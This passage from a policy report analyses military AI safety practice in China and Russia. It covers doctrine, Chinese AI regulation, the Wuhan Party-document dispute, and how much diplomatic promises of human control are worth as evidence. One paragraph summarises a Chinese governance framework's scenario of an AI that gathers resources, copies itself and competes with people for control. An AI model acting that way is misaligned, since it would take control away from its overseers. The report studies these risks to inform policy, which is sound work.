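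Russia's submission defines human control loosely. It allows the power to step in to belong to "a human operator or the upper-level control system", and the second could be another machine. It also allows states to ensure human control "by means other than direct control". Russia objects to terms such as "meaningful human control", "predictability" and "explainability", arguing that they have no general relation to law and politicise the debate. Chinese engineers use several of the same words for technical problems they want to solve. Russia objects to the words as legal standards, and its submission calls for comprehensive tests at every stage of a weapon's life. But without agreed terms, it is harder for outsiders to hold Russia to any standard.

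Russian officers debate future war in journals such as Voennaya Mysl ("Military Thought"). Samuel Bendett and other CNA analysts follow this literature. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022) contains translations of three articles written after the invasion of Ukraine. In one, from Voennaya Mysl, two generals and a reserve colonel list the active use of unmanned and robotic weapons among the common features of future wars. They also observe that more complex command systems have more vulnerable points, but they raise this as a way to defeat a technologically advanced enemy.

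Another of the articles argues that military AI is developing far faster than Russian or international rules and recommends new ones. Read as an admission, this suggests that at least one author thought Russia's own rules inadequate in the year of the concept. The government has since told the UN that it sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. The difference shows that Russian authors can depart from the official line on this subject, and that a journal article may have little influence on the ministry's decisions.

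Russian texts, like Chinese ones, promise human control now but predict less of it later. The Azure Forum's *Russian military debates AI development and use* reports that public statements present AI as a tool that prepares information for a final human decision. But Russian military thinkers expect an "intellectualization" of weapons, in which AI takes over creative tasks traditionally reserved for people.

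Officials' remarks about military AI can look contradictory because they may mean different things by the term. In 2022 Vasily Yelistratov, who headed the defence ministry's AI department, told the state news agency TASS that AI "is present in all weapons". A year later another senior official, Alexander Osadchuk, said AI would never have the right to use weapons. *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (Nadibaidze, 2022) compares Russia's plans for military AI with its capabilities. Russia has had highly automated missiles since Soviet times, and these are more advanced than its machine-learning systems. Yelistratov, who was speaking at an arms show, may well have counted the older automation as AI, so his remark is poor evidence that Russia had handed decisions to machine-learning systems.

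The war in Ukraine should be the best test of how well these texts reflect what the military actually does, but there is little public evidence about Russian safety practice there. Yelistratov said in TASS's *Russia uses Ukraine combat experience to improve weapon systems* (2022) that his department used feedback from the front to make weapons "more efficient and smarter". Such feedback could also include reports of strikes on the wrong target, but he spoke only of effectiveness.

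Wang and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that most drones in the war were still flown manually and did not coordinate. People therefore control most of these weapons for a practical reason, and would do so whether or not Russia had a concept. That will change if jamming pushes both armies towards drones that can finish an attack without a radio link. Analysts could then check whether Russian units keep to the limits on targets, area and duration that their government listed for the UN.

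## Reading laws, standards and Party documents

Unlike officers' articles, which show what soldiers argue about, laws and standards show what the state has ordered. China publishes many rules on AI, but civilian regulators wrote nearly all of them for companies. An outsider therefore has to work out what a rule about chatbots can reveal about a military command.

### The order of authority

In China, decisions of the Communist Party's Central Committee rank highest, followed by five-year plans. The Central Committee adopts recommendations for a plan, and the legislature, the National People's Congress, then approves the full text. Laws, passed by the Congress or its Standing Committee, rank third, followed by guidelines from the State Council (the cabinet), rules and opinions from ministries, and technical standards. The Central Military Commission writes the armed forces' regulations separately.

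Party offices also take part at lower levels. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, a web page that tracks the law's passage, lists the Party's cyberspace office as a principal drafter of the latest amendment. That office and the state's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), are the same organisation under two names.

Most Chinese rules open by citing the higher texts they implement, so a reader can trace a phrase back through those texts. For example, a draft on AI ethics reviews, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), cites a law on scientific progress and a set of opinions on research ethics. These citations are weak evidence that the leadership cares about a particular rule, because drafters routinely cite higher authority.

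Some phrases pass from higher-level documents to lower-level ones without becoming more specific. The idea of balancing "development and security" appears in the Cybersecurity Law, in the generative AI measures of 2023, and in the CAC's May 2026 comments on AI agents, which the Chinese politics newsletter Sinocism translated. None of these passages explains what an official should do when the two aims conflict.

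Other phrases gain numerical targets as they spread. The State Council's "AI plus" campaign promotes AI throughout the economy. According to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), the CAC and two other agencies issued guidelines on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) to implement the campaign. Caixin Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) connects the guidelines to a goal of 70% adoption of agents and smart devices by 2027.

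"Loss of control" seems to have first appeared in lower-ranking documents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces it to the first AI Safety Governance Framework, issued in September 2024 by the national standards committee for cybersecurity. That text describes a future AI that gathers resources, copies itself and competes with people for control. The risk was therefore already in the first version, although Thorbecke credits the third, of 2026, with adding it. The 2025 version made "preventing loss of control" a principle, the agent guidelines named it as a risk, and in July 2026 Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". A Chinese diplomatic initiative had already made the general promise of human control in 2023, but readers who followed only leaders' speeches would have missed the more specific scenario.

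### What the main instruments require

The table covers the texts that matter most in late 2026.

| Instrument | Force | Testing, filing and incidents | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Ministry rule with penalties | Security assessment and algorithm filing for services that could sway public opinion; reports of illegal content | Nothing |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026 | Law, with fines up to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) | Emergency plans and reports of cybersecurity incidents; no test specific to AI | Only general state support for monitoring AI risks |
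| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026 | Guidance | Five levels of risk in the 2025 version | A scenario and a principle |
| Guidelines on agents, May 2026 | Ministry opinions | Developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour | Named as a security risk |
| Fifteenth five-year plan, 2026–2030 | Tasks for government bodies | Officials promise laws and safety standards | Planned standards, with no date |

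The law firm Haynes Boone's *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* describes the 2024 framework as non-binding and compares it with a voluntary risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treats the 2025 version as a comprehensive account of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. The 2025 version is therefore good evidence of what government advisers believe, but much weaker evidence of safety practice.

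The five-year plan mostly commits the government to writing more rules. A single sentence in the Party's October 2025 recommendations for the plan calls for better AI laws, policies, rules on use and ethical guidelines. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning agency, gave more detail at a press conference on the plan. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports, lists planned laws on data, computing power and algorithms, and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. The digest found no timetable. The day after the press conference, Caixin reported that China still had no national law devoted to AI.

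According to Sina Finance, Wang also cited several AI safety incidents around the world in 2026 as a reason for urgency, and added that a Chinese model had helped to deal with an international incident. He was making a case for global cooperation, so his remarks are poor evidence of how China handles incidents in its own programs.

The amended Cybersecurity Law has the firmest rules on incidents, but it defines cybersecurity in terms of attacks on networks and accidents that affect them. The duty to report would probably not apply if a targeting model mistook a bus for a tank while its network was working normally. In Zhao's terms, the law mostly covers threats to the system and hardly covers harm the system does to its surroundings.

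*Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (CSET translation, 2026) requires anyone who publishes information about software flaws or intrusions to follow state regulations, with fines of up to one million yuan for violations. Officials must release warnings that concern the public, but they decide which ones do. Analysts should therefore assume that a smaller share of AI security failures becomes public in China than in a country without such a rule.

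### Separating content control from accident prevention

A reader can tell the two apart by asking what triggers each duty. The generative AI measures, reproduced in English in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), require a provider to act and report when it discovers illegal content. The banned content includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system, violence, obscenity and false information. A model's wrong answer about a drug dose might count as false information, but the drafters plainly had politics in mind.

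The regulator made this clearer when it revised the draft. The draft required every public provider to apply for a security assessment, but the final measures require it only for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). The requirement now depends on a service's influence over people rather than its potential to cause accidents, so software that steers a warehouse robot would not need an assessment, even if the robot were dangerous.

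The fines in the Cybersecurity Law allow a rough comparison of priorities. A company that neglects its basic protection duties or its incident plan faces a first fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan. A company that fails to delete banned content faces 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. Regulators can also revoke its licence, a penalty that the article on neglected protection does not include. In exceptionally severe cases, either violation can bring a fine of up to 10 million yuan.

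Article 20 of China's Cybersecurity Law, added in the 2025 amendment, is the law's only article devoted to AI. It commits the state to support AI research, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring. It names no responsible agency, and the chapter on penalties does not mention it. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025) explains that the article was added because legislators, local governments and the public had asked for the law to address AI, including by supporting innovation.

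Content control still matters to analysts who study accidents, because it shows what the state can do when it wants to. Regulators have made companies build banks of test questions, file their algorithms and explain their training data to inspectors. They could use the same procedures to check whether a model helps people make weapons. If they seldom do, they more likely lack interest than means.

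### Who falls outside each rule

The generative AI measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 expressly excludes companies, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. This exclusion covers a company's own models before release. It also covers PLA models that run only on a base, although the article does not mention the PLA.

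The Cybersecurity Law, by contrast, covers every network in mainland China and makes exceptions near the end. Article 79 leaves military networks to the Central Military Commission. Under Article 78, networks that hold state secrets must also follow secrecy rules. Under Article 72, a state agency that neglects its duties is ordered to correct the problem and its responsible staff face discipline, but the agency pays no fine. Neither the law nor the measures exempt intelligence services by name. The law mentions state security agencies mainly as bodies that network operators must help. The secrecy and discipline clauses would cover most of what these agencies do with AI.

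The lower-ranking texts are narrower still. AGORA's editors note that *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* mainly concerns the private sector. The industry ministry's draft *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), translated by CSET, sorts AI standards into 45 named categories. Two concern security and governance, thirteen cover uses such as farming, finance and health care, and none covers defence.

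One published text does address the government's own use of AI. In October 2025 the CAC and the planning agency issued advice for civilian agencies that adopt large models. CSET translated it as *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2026). The editors note that it does not specify how agencies should choose their models. It is the closest thing in the public record to a rule for a state program, and it suggests that regulators think rules for companies are not enough.

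### What civilian rules reveal about a military program

Civilian rules affect military AI mainly through shared suppliers. The PLA buys from private companies and builds on models such as DeepSeek's, so some of its systems start from a model whose developer has already undergone a civilian assessment. But that assessment looked for banned content, and engineers who retrain the model on military data may undo some of the developer's work. Safety engineers trained under civilian standards may also bring their habits to defence work, although published texts cannot show how often.

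Civilian rules provide almost no evidence about the PLA's own rules. As an invented example, suppose civilian regulators would publish advice on loss of control with a probability of 0.6 if the PLA had similar internal rules and 0.5 if it had none. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so publication would raise an analyst's belief that the PLA has such rules from 50% to about 55%.

Article 79 is slightly more useful because it makes the Central Military Commission responsible for regulating the protection of military networks. An analyst can assume that rules on military network security exist and are probably detailed. The article does not indicate whether the Commission has also written rules on testing a target-recognition model. Russia's 2022 concept for weapons with AI leaves outsiders in a similar position, except that Moscow has confirmed that the document exists.

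Analysts also commonly make the opposite mistake of concluding that the military has no rules because every strict rule exempts it. The Pentagon, too, works largely under its own directives, and civilian American law is not evidence that it does no testing.

### Telling a priority from a slogan

A priority usually comes with money, a named body responsible for delivering it, a deadline, and penalties for failure. The 70% adoption target has a number and a year, and three agencies signed the guidelines connected to it. The same guidelines include safety duties for developers, but as The Straits Times describes them, these call for improvement without a figure or a date. This suggests that in 2027 officials will have to answer for adoption rather than safety.

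Numerical targets can mislead when a ministry can meet them just by producing documents. The industry ministry's 2024 draft called for at least 50 new national and industry standards by 2026 and participation in at least 20 international ones. In November 2026 the market regulator announced that China had led work on 78 international AI standards, 29 general and 49 for particular sectors, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). The two international figures aren't directly comparable, because leading is more than taking part and the 78 may include older work. The total shows how hard officials worked on writing standards, but not whether any company follows them.

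The legislature's own schedule is a good test of whether a promised law is on its way. The Cybersecurity Law amendment was in the top category of the Standing Committee's five-year legislative plan and in its annual plans for 2024 and 2025, and the committee passed it in October 2025. When an official promises to "accelerate" an AI law, an analyst can check whether a bill appears in the next annual plan. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called in September 2026 for the swift creation of a system to control AI risks. Such a call deserves little weight until an agency is assigned the work.

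Enforcement records are the strongest evidence. The Cybersecurity Law requires regulators to disclose violations under the relevant rules, so an analyst could collect a year of published penalties and count how many were for undeleted content and how many for poor protection or unreported incidents. Many more penalties for content would fit the pattern of the fines, although banned content is also easier for inspectors to find. No such records are public for a military command, so the analyst has to rely on purchases and the rare news of a dismissal.

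Rules often fail for lack of money. In September 2019 Yuan Zhiming, who directed the highest-security laboratory at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, wrote in a journal article that China's advanced biosafety laboratories "generally neglected" maintenance costs and that some had almost no operating funds. China had biosafety rules at the time, but his article is a much better guide to practice. It appeared only weeks before the events in the best-known dispute over how to read Party documents.

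### The Wuhan documents

On 27 October 2022, Republican staff of the US Senate's health committee published an interim report concluding that the Covid-19 pandemic was "more likely than not, the result of a research ...". ProPublica and Vanity Fair, which had seen the findings in advance, published a joint article the next day. The corrected version, ProPublica's *A Secret Language of Chinese Officialdom*, describes how Toy Reid, a member of the Senate team, read the Wuhan institute's website.

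The institute had 16 Party branches, whose members regularly posted reports of their meetings and achievements. Reid, a former State Department officer fluent in Chinese, argued that officials hint at embarrassing matters in a code that even native speakers struggle to follow. He relied mainly on two texts from November 2019.

The first, dated 12 November, came from the Party branch at the high-security laboratory. It compared opening stored test tubes to opening Pandora's box and urged staff to avoid errors. In Reid's translation, it added that "every time this has happened," Party members had run to the front line. Reid took this as a sign that something had gone wrong.

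The second was a summary of a safety seminar on 19 November. Ji Changzheng, who was responsible for safety at the institute's parent body, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told managers that he brought spoken and written instructions from Xi Jinping and the premier, Li Keqiang, and described a "complex and grave situation". The summary used the word *pishi*, the notes a leader writes on a report for subordinates to carry out. Reid inferred that Xi had heard about a crisis at the institute.

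The Senate team read these texts alongside purchase notices and patents. In December 2019 institute staff applied to patent a device for filtering the air in containers for infected animals, and described it as urgently needed. In a November 2020 application, they warned that disinfectant could corrode steel and let pathogens escape. The team took the purchases and patents as signs that the institute was struggling to keep its laboratories safe.

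ProPublica and Vanity Fair showed the texts to experts on Party language. Three agreed that the seminar summary looked urgent and concerned some biosafety emergency, and two of them thought that Xi himself had probably written a note. One longtime analyst of the Party cautioned that Ji might have used the leaders' names without their knowledge. According to the article, the documents did not identify the affected laboratory or the emergency.

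Translators objected within days, mostly to the words "Every time this has happened". They read "this" as the dangerous work of opening samples, and the sentence as ordinary praise for Party members who go first. Asia Times notes that the Senate staff had printed the disputed passage in bold. Zhihua Chen, a data scientist born in China, said that Reid had mistranslated a key sentence and that a text should be translated correctly before anyone looks for hidden meaning in it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ProPublica and Vanity Fair are pushing the COVID lab-leak theory* (2022). The American journalist James Fallows wrote that everyone he knew in Chinese translation was critical, and stressed that their doubts about the article were unrelated to whether the virus came from a laboratory.

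The publishers first replied that the postings "are often opaque and open to varying interpretations". That is true, but it weakens an article that relied on one interpretation. ProPublica brought in at least two translators after publication, according to *ProPublica scrambles to check translation in COVID origin story* (Tani, 2022). The two publishers then commissioned three Chinese-language experts, who found the passage ambiguous and Reid's version plausible but not the only possible reading. ProPublica stood by the story but published a corrected version and a separate article on the criticisms, according to a notice in Asia Times (2022).

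A plausible translation can be almost useless as evidence if the innocent meaning is much more common. Suppose, with invented figures, that a Party branch praises members for braving dangerous work in 20% of its reports, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Suppose also that it alludes to an accident in 4% of reports after one has happened and in 1% otherwise. If the two kinds of sentence look alike, such a sentence appears in 24% of reports after an accident and 21% otherwise, a likelihood ratio of about 1.14. An analyst who thought an accident 50% likely should raise that to 53%.

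The seminar is better evidence, partly because Reid checked how Ji usually behaved. He found no mention of a *pishi* in nine other visits Ji made before the pandemic. But nine visits is a small sample. If Ji mentioned one on 28% of his routine visits, nine visits in a row without a mention would still happen about one time in 20.

A national campaign could also explain Ji's words. Three students had died in a laboratory explosion in Beijing in December 2018. Xi warned about risks in state laboratories the next month, and in October 2019 legislators were debating a biosecurity law. Officials at many institutes probably heard stern lectures that autumn. According to the institute's summary, Ji discussed safety incidents in China and abroad "in recent years", which fits a general lecture at least as well as a response to a local emergency.

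The patents suggest a long-standing problem more than a sudden one. Applicants have to describe a need to sell their invention, so the phrase "urgently needed" means little. But emails released after a lawsuit show that Yuan asked an American official in July 2016 which disinfectants to use in the new laboratory. The email and the 2020 patent both suggest that the laboratory was difficult to disinfect. Inspectors had also found badly stored virus samples in 2011 or 2018. Together with Yuan's article, these records make a fairly strong case that the institute had weak safety practice, and none of them requires decoding Party language. However, they do not show that an accident happened in November 2019.

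*Muddy Waters* (2024), a longer report published at Texas A&M University, returned to the same material and added work orders. One of its headings refers to events "consistent with" a possible safety incident that autumn, though the events are also consistent with routine maintenance.

Comparing Wuhan's Party news with that of its sister institutes would have tested Reid's reading directly. The Chinese Academy of Sciences oversees more than 100 institutes, and many post Party news. If several others reported instructions from Xi and Li on safety in the same weeks, the campaign would be the better explanation, but if only Wuhan did, Reid's reading would be much more plausible. An analyst who finds an alarming phrase on the Party page of a military AI institute can make the same comparison with its sister institutes in an afternoon, as long as the pages are still online.

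## Judging public statements and diplomatic promises

Unlike party documents, which instruct people inside a state, diplomatic statements are promises to foreigners, who can seldom enforce them. For example, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. To judge what this promise shows about how either army behaves, an outsider has to ask whether a careless government would have made it too.

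### Cheap talk and costly signals

Scholars of international relations call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) explains that such statements are not credible evidence of a government's plans, because a government with bad intentions can make them as easily as one with good intentions. A costly signal is a statement or act that would damage the sender's interests if it were insincere.

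*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from Georgetown's CSET, applies this idea to AI. It uses the four kinds of cost that Quek (2020) classified in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. The examples in the table are CSET's.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example | Weakness as evidence about a secret program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever happens later | Building test ranges | The ranges may serve only to make weapons more effective |
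| Tied hands | Later, and only for breaking the promise | A public pledge, or a vote in an international body | Outsiders may never learn of the breach |
| Instalment cost | Later, in regular payments | Lasting verification of AI systems | Inspectors may see secrets, so careful states refuse too |
| Reducible cost | At once, but the sender can recover it | Investing in models that people can interpret | An army may want such models for other reasons |

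A pledge constrains a government only if someone will punish the government for breaking it. At home, that could be voters, legislators or the press. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the breach seemed to help the United States. Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections and they control the press, so they would probably be punished even less at home for breaking a promise about a secret weapon.

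A promise or offer is better evidence of sincerity when it is much harder for an insincere government to make than for a sincere one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of careful governments and 80% of careless ones would promise human control. The promise has a likelihood ratio of 1.125, so it raises an analyst's belief that a government is careful from 50% to 53%. If 30% of careful governments but only 3% of careless ones would let foreigners inspect their tests, an offer of inspection would raise that belief from 50% to 91%. A refusal would lower it only to 42%, because most careful governments would refuse too.

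Promises about the future are also less reliable because the gains from breaking them may grow until they exceed any penalty, and because the people in charge may change. Patell and Guest raise both problems in studying whether the United States could reassure rivals that it would never use very powerful AI to destroy them. The same problems affect safety promises. For example, an air force can easily require a person to approve every strike in peacetime, but the rule becomes a handicap in a war in which jamming cuts the drones' radio links.

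### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Peru in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* quotes the agreement alongside a PLA Daily article repeating the newspaper's usual promise that commanders make the final decisions.

The agreement between Biden and Xi to keep nuclear decisions under human control required little of either side. The Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop", so Biden accepted no new limits. Xi has removed most of the generals he appointed to the Central Military Commission, and a leader who guards his authority that closely would probably not want to hand the nuclear decision to software. Neither side offered inspections or announced new spending.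 Both a careful government and a careless one would have agreed, so the statement is almost no evidence of safety practice in either country.

The joint statement is also narrower than the American rule. It covers only the decision itself, while the 2022 review covers every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision, which would include analyzing warning data. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president believed it, a human would still have made the decision. Some of the Chinese authors whom Bresnick read were worried about this use of AI.

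Like the PLA Daily's promises, the statement is more useful as a baseline for spotting a change of wording. Each government's reputation would also suffer somewhat if evidence of automated launch came out. In his reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, proposes that both sides also pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. Such a pledge would demand more of them, because it would rule out something that both militaries might want to do.

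### Narrow definitions at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for over a decade, under a UN convention on conventional weapons. In 2018 China said it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it did not call for a ban on developing them. Its working paper that year listed five features of the weapons it had in mind. They kill, they act without human control throughout the task, nobody can stop them once they start, they strike indiscriminately, and they teach themselves new abilities that exceed human expectations.

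Hardly any army would want such a weapon. A drone that chose its own targets but had an off switch would fall outside the definition, so China could support the ban and still build the drone. Russia defines the weapons as fully autonomous unmanned devices "other than ordnance", which arguably leaves out a self-guided munition that destroys itself with its target. Russia's 2025 submission is similarly loose in its wording on human control.

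These definitions are better evidence than the promises attached to them, because diplomats argued over the wording and chose what to leave out. They suggest that both governments want to stay free to build highly autonomous weapons. They do not show that either would skip the tests, because a careful army with good autonomous weapons would also want a definition that excluded them.

The same reasoning applies to the United States, which has also resisted a binding treaty. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not oblige anyone to approve each strike. But the directive also requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before use, though officials can waive the review in an emergency. These reviews take time and leave records that Congress can ask for, so requiring them is a more demanding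 commitment than a speech in Geneva.

### The summits on responsible military AI

A separate series of summits has produced non-binding documents. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed the first in The Hague in 2023. The United States endorsed the next one, in Seoul in 2024, but China declined. In February 2026, in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of 85 countries signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

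A government that refuses to sign such a text must see some disadvantage in signing, but that disadvantage may have nothing to do with safety. China may not want to follow an agenda set by American allies, and two months after Seoul it agreed to the nuclear statement with Biden. The United States changed its position between Seoul and A Coruña after a change of president, which is the problem of changing leaders that Patell and Guest describe. The American reversal is modest evidence about the new administration's attitude to international rules, and weaker evidence about how the Pentagon tests its systems.

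### The contacts of 2026

Washington and Beijing talked about AI more in 2026 than in any earlier year. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts the AI talks among the main results of the May summit in Beijing. In September the two sides held a first dialogue on AI within their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington, where he called for AI to stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs on the technology, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

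Both governments put a commitment from that visit in writing. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. The matching texts are good evidence that the two sides agreed on the wording. But Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

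Bessent's statement in November about humans and military decisions is weaker evidence, because it is one official's account of a conversation between two leaders. An analyst should look for the same promise in Chinese texts before treating it as a commitment by both sides. The wording is also loose, since an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it is still "involved". Yarhi-Milo argues that political leaders tend to overlook costly signals and give too much weight to vivid ones, such as personal impressions of a foreign leader. Outside analysts could make the same mistake with news from a summit.

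Trump's reluctance to add guardrails may be more informative than the promises. He said in September that he did not want them because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A president trying to reassure foreigners would not volunteer this, although it may please supporters at home.

How much a promise means also depends on whether the institutions behind it have the authority and expertise to carry it out. Neither China's commerce ministry nor the US Treasury can tell its country's military how to test a targeting system. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the Americans sent technical experts to the May 2024 talks in Geneva, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces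 New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers that Beijing saw such talks mainly as a way to stabilise relations, and that Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk. Asia Society warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process".

So far the incident channel is a promise with few visible costs. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Named staff, an agreed list of reportable incidents and regular drills would be instalment costs. A government that reported its own accident would bear a far greater cost and give much better evidence of sincerity, but outsiders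 might never hear of the alert.

### Safety-washing

Safety-washing, a term modelled on "greenwashing", means presenting work or promises as safety when they do little or nothing to reduce risk. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for presenting gains in general ability as gains in safety. They found that scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general ability, so a developer can report "safety progress" just by training a larger model.

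*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a study of how AI companies show good intentions, raises three questions that help to detect such signaling: how hard it is to send the signal without doing the work, how its meaning depends on context, and whether that meaning drifts as people find ways to profit from it. The phrase "human control" is weak on all three counts. Any government can claim it, Russia and the PLA Daily both use it loosely, and its meaning could shrink as weapons gain autonomy.

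Several signs help to separate sincere work from safety-washing, for states and companies alike. One is that the work could have embarrassed the organization behind it. DeepSeek's outside assessment meets this test because DeepSeek gave up a veto over the findings, which a company that only wanted good publicity would have been less likely to do. An American laboratory that lets outside testers publish without its approval deserves the same credit, and one that releases only its own summary deserves less. For a military, a comparable sign would be a test office that had publicly delayed a weapon its commanders wanted.

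A promise is also more credible when the sender accepts a loss it could have avoided. *Decoding Intentions*, a CSET paper, treats the American AI company Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released a similar product as a costly signal of restraint, because Anthropic gave up the chance to be first. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, then sat on the board of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, which made her praise awkward for her and therefore more credible. Still, a small company might also delay because its product is not ready, and outsiders learned of Anthropic's reasons from Anthropic.

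A safety claim is hard to interpret when it also serves the commercial or military interest of whoever makes it. OpenAI gave safety as one reason for its secrecy about GPT-4, but a company concerned only with competition would have been just as secretive. The same problem arises when a PLA unit improves its target recognition and calls the result "safe and reliable". Analysts should look for work that reduces harm without improving performance, such as testing target recognition on civilian vehicles, because it is better evidence than an organization's description of its own work.

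### What a state gains from denial

A state that hides an accident avoids the reputational damage of admitting it but risks greater damage if the truth comes out. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government loses 10 units of reputation if it admits an accident and 40 if it is caught lying. Denial is then the better choice if the chance of exposure is below 25%. A government that denies an accident should expect to lose 32 units if 80% of accidents become public, but only 2 if 5% do, compared with the 10 it would lose by admitting it.

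Military AI is likely to be nearer the lower figure. Kahl notes that outsiders can hardly tell which drones or satellites use AI software at all. A government may therefore need to deny only AI's role in an accident. It can admit that a drone crashed and blame the weather or the pilot. The Soviet story of tainted meat similarly admitted the deaths but gave a false cause. Conversely, a commander who ordered a bad strike may falsely blame the software.

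A plain denial is poor evidence, since innocent governments deny accusations too. If 95% of innocent governments and 90% of guilty ones would deny an accident, a denial lowers an analyst's estimate that it happened only from 50% to 49%. A denial is more informative when it contains details that others can check, because a false detail can expose the lie, and more informative still if the government opens the site. Some agencies refuse to confirm or deny anything, because if they denied only the false reports, their silence would confirm the true ones.

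Hiding safeguards can be equally rational, so outsiders can't assume that a silent state is careless. A published safeguard can help an enemy, and Kahl adds that transparency may raise fears of espionage. Publishing a safeguard also constrains a government, because every later accident looks like a broken promise. For these reasons, a cautious military lawyer might advise a careful program to say nothing.

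States can partly avoid this difficulty. Kahl suggests that the two countries exchange their testing principles and documentation processes but not their code. They could also notify each other of exercises with AI-enabled systems, such as drone swarms, and share the safety lessons afterwards. These steps reveal how a program works without revealing when its weapons fail, so an analyst would have slightly more reason to suspect a state that refused them than one that refused to publish test results.

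### Unofficial dialogue as evidence

Experts who meet without official status can discuss more than diplomats can. According to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), American, Indian, European and Chinese experts finished a white paper on testing military AI in December 2024, after nearly two years of discussion. CNAS, an American research organisation, calls the talks a "track 2" dialogue, meaning one between private citizens, in this case academics. Earlier meetings in the series also included former military, diplomatic and intelligence officials.

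*AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* lists 22 practices, many of them more demanding than anything the governments have promised. It calls for testing systems in conditions as close as possible to real operations, checking whether operators can supervise them under those conditions, and having "red teams" attack a system's design before anyone deploys it. It also calls for an explicit limit on errors in any military system that includes generative AI. Until states have more experience, it advises them to follow the precautionary principle, which means proceeding cautiously when the effects of a new technology are unknown or in dispute.

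The language is weaker for practices that would require governments to give up some secrecy. Testing "must" include realistic data, but governments "should consider" standards for investigating serious incidents, which would have to protect classified information. The experts also ask states to publish parts of their testing procedures, such as their criteria for rating how severe an accident would be. Publishing those criteria would be a fairly credible signal because the state would be giving up some secrecy, and outsiders could easily check whether it had done so.

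The white paper is good evidence that some Chinese specialists understand how to test military AI and felt free to endorse these practices in front of foreigners. It is much weaker evidence of what the PLA does. The participants could not commit their governments. A Chinese expert might endorse the practices because the PLA already follows them, because it doesn't but should, or because agreement makes China look responsible. The American signatures are no better evidence of conduct, since the Pentagon was about to publish a guidebook with much of the same advice.

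Unofficial talks are more informative when participants criticise their own side or complicate its message. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019, writes in his reply to Sisson that a state must be able to demonstrate human control, not just claim it. He adds that in many systems that nominally keep a human in charge, the person often gives only formal approval. He does not name a country, but the remark applies to the PLA's promises as well as the Pentagon's. CISS, the Tsinghua centre that co-hosts the dialogue, has published a complaint that Beijing has not set out a clear public agenda for the new official talks. Both criticisms are mild, but they are more credible than another assurance would be because neither helps Chinese diplomats.

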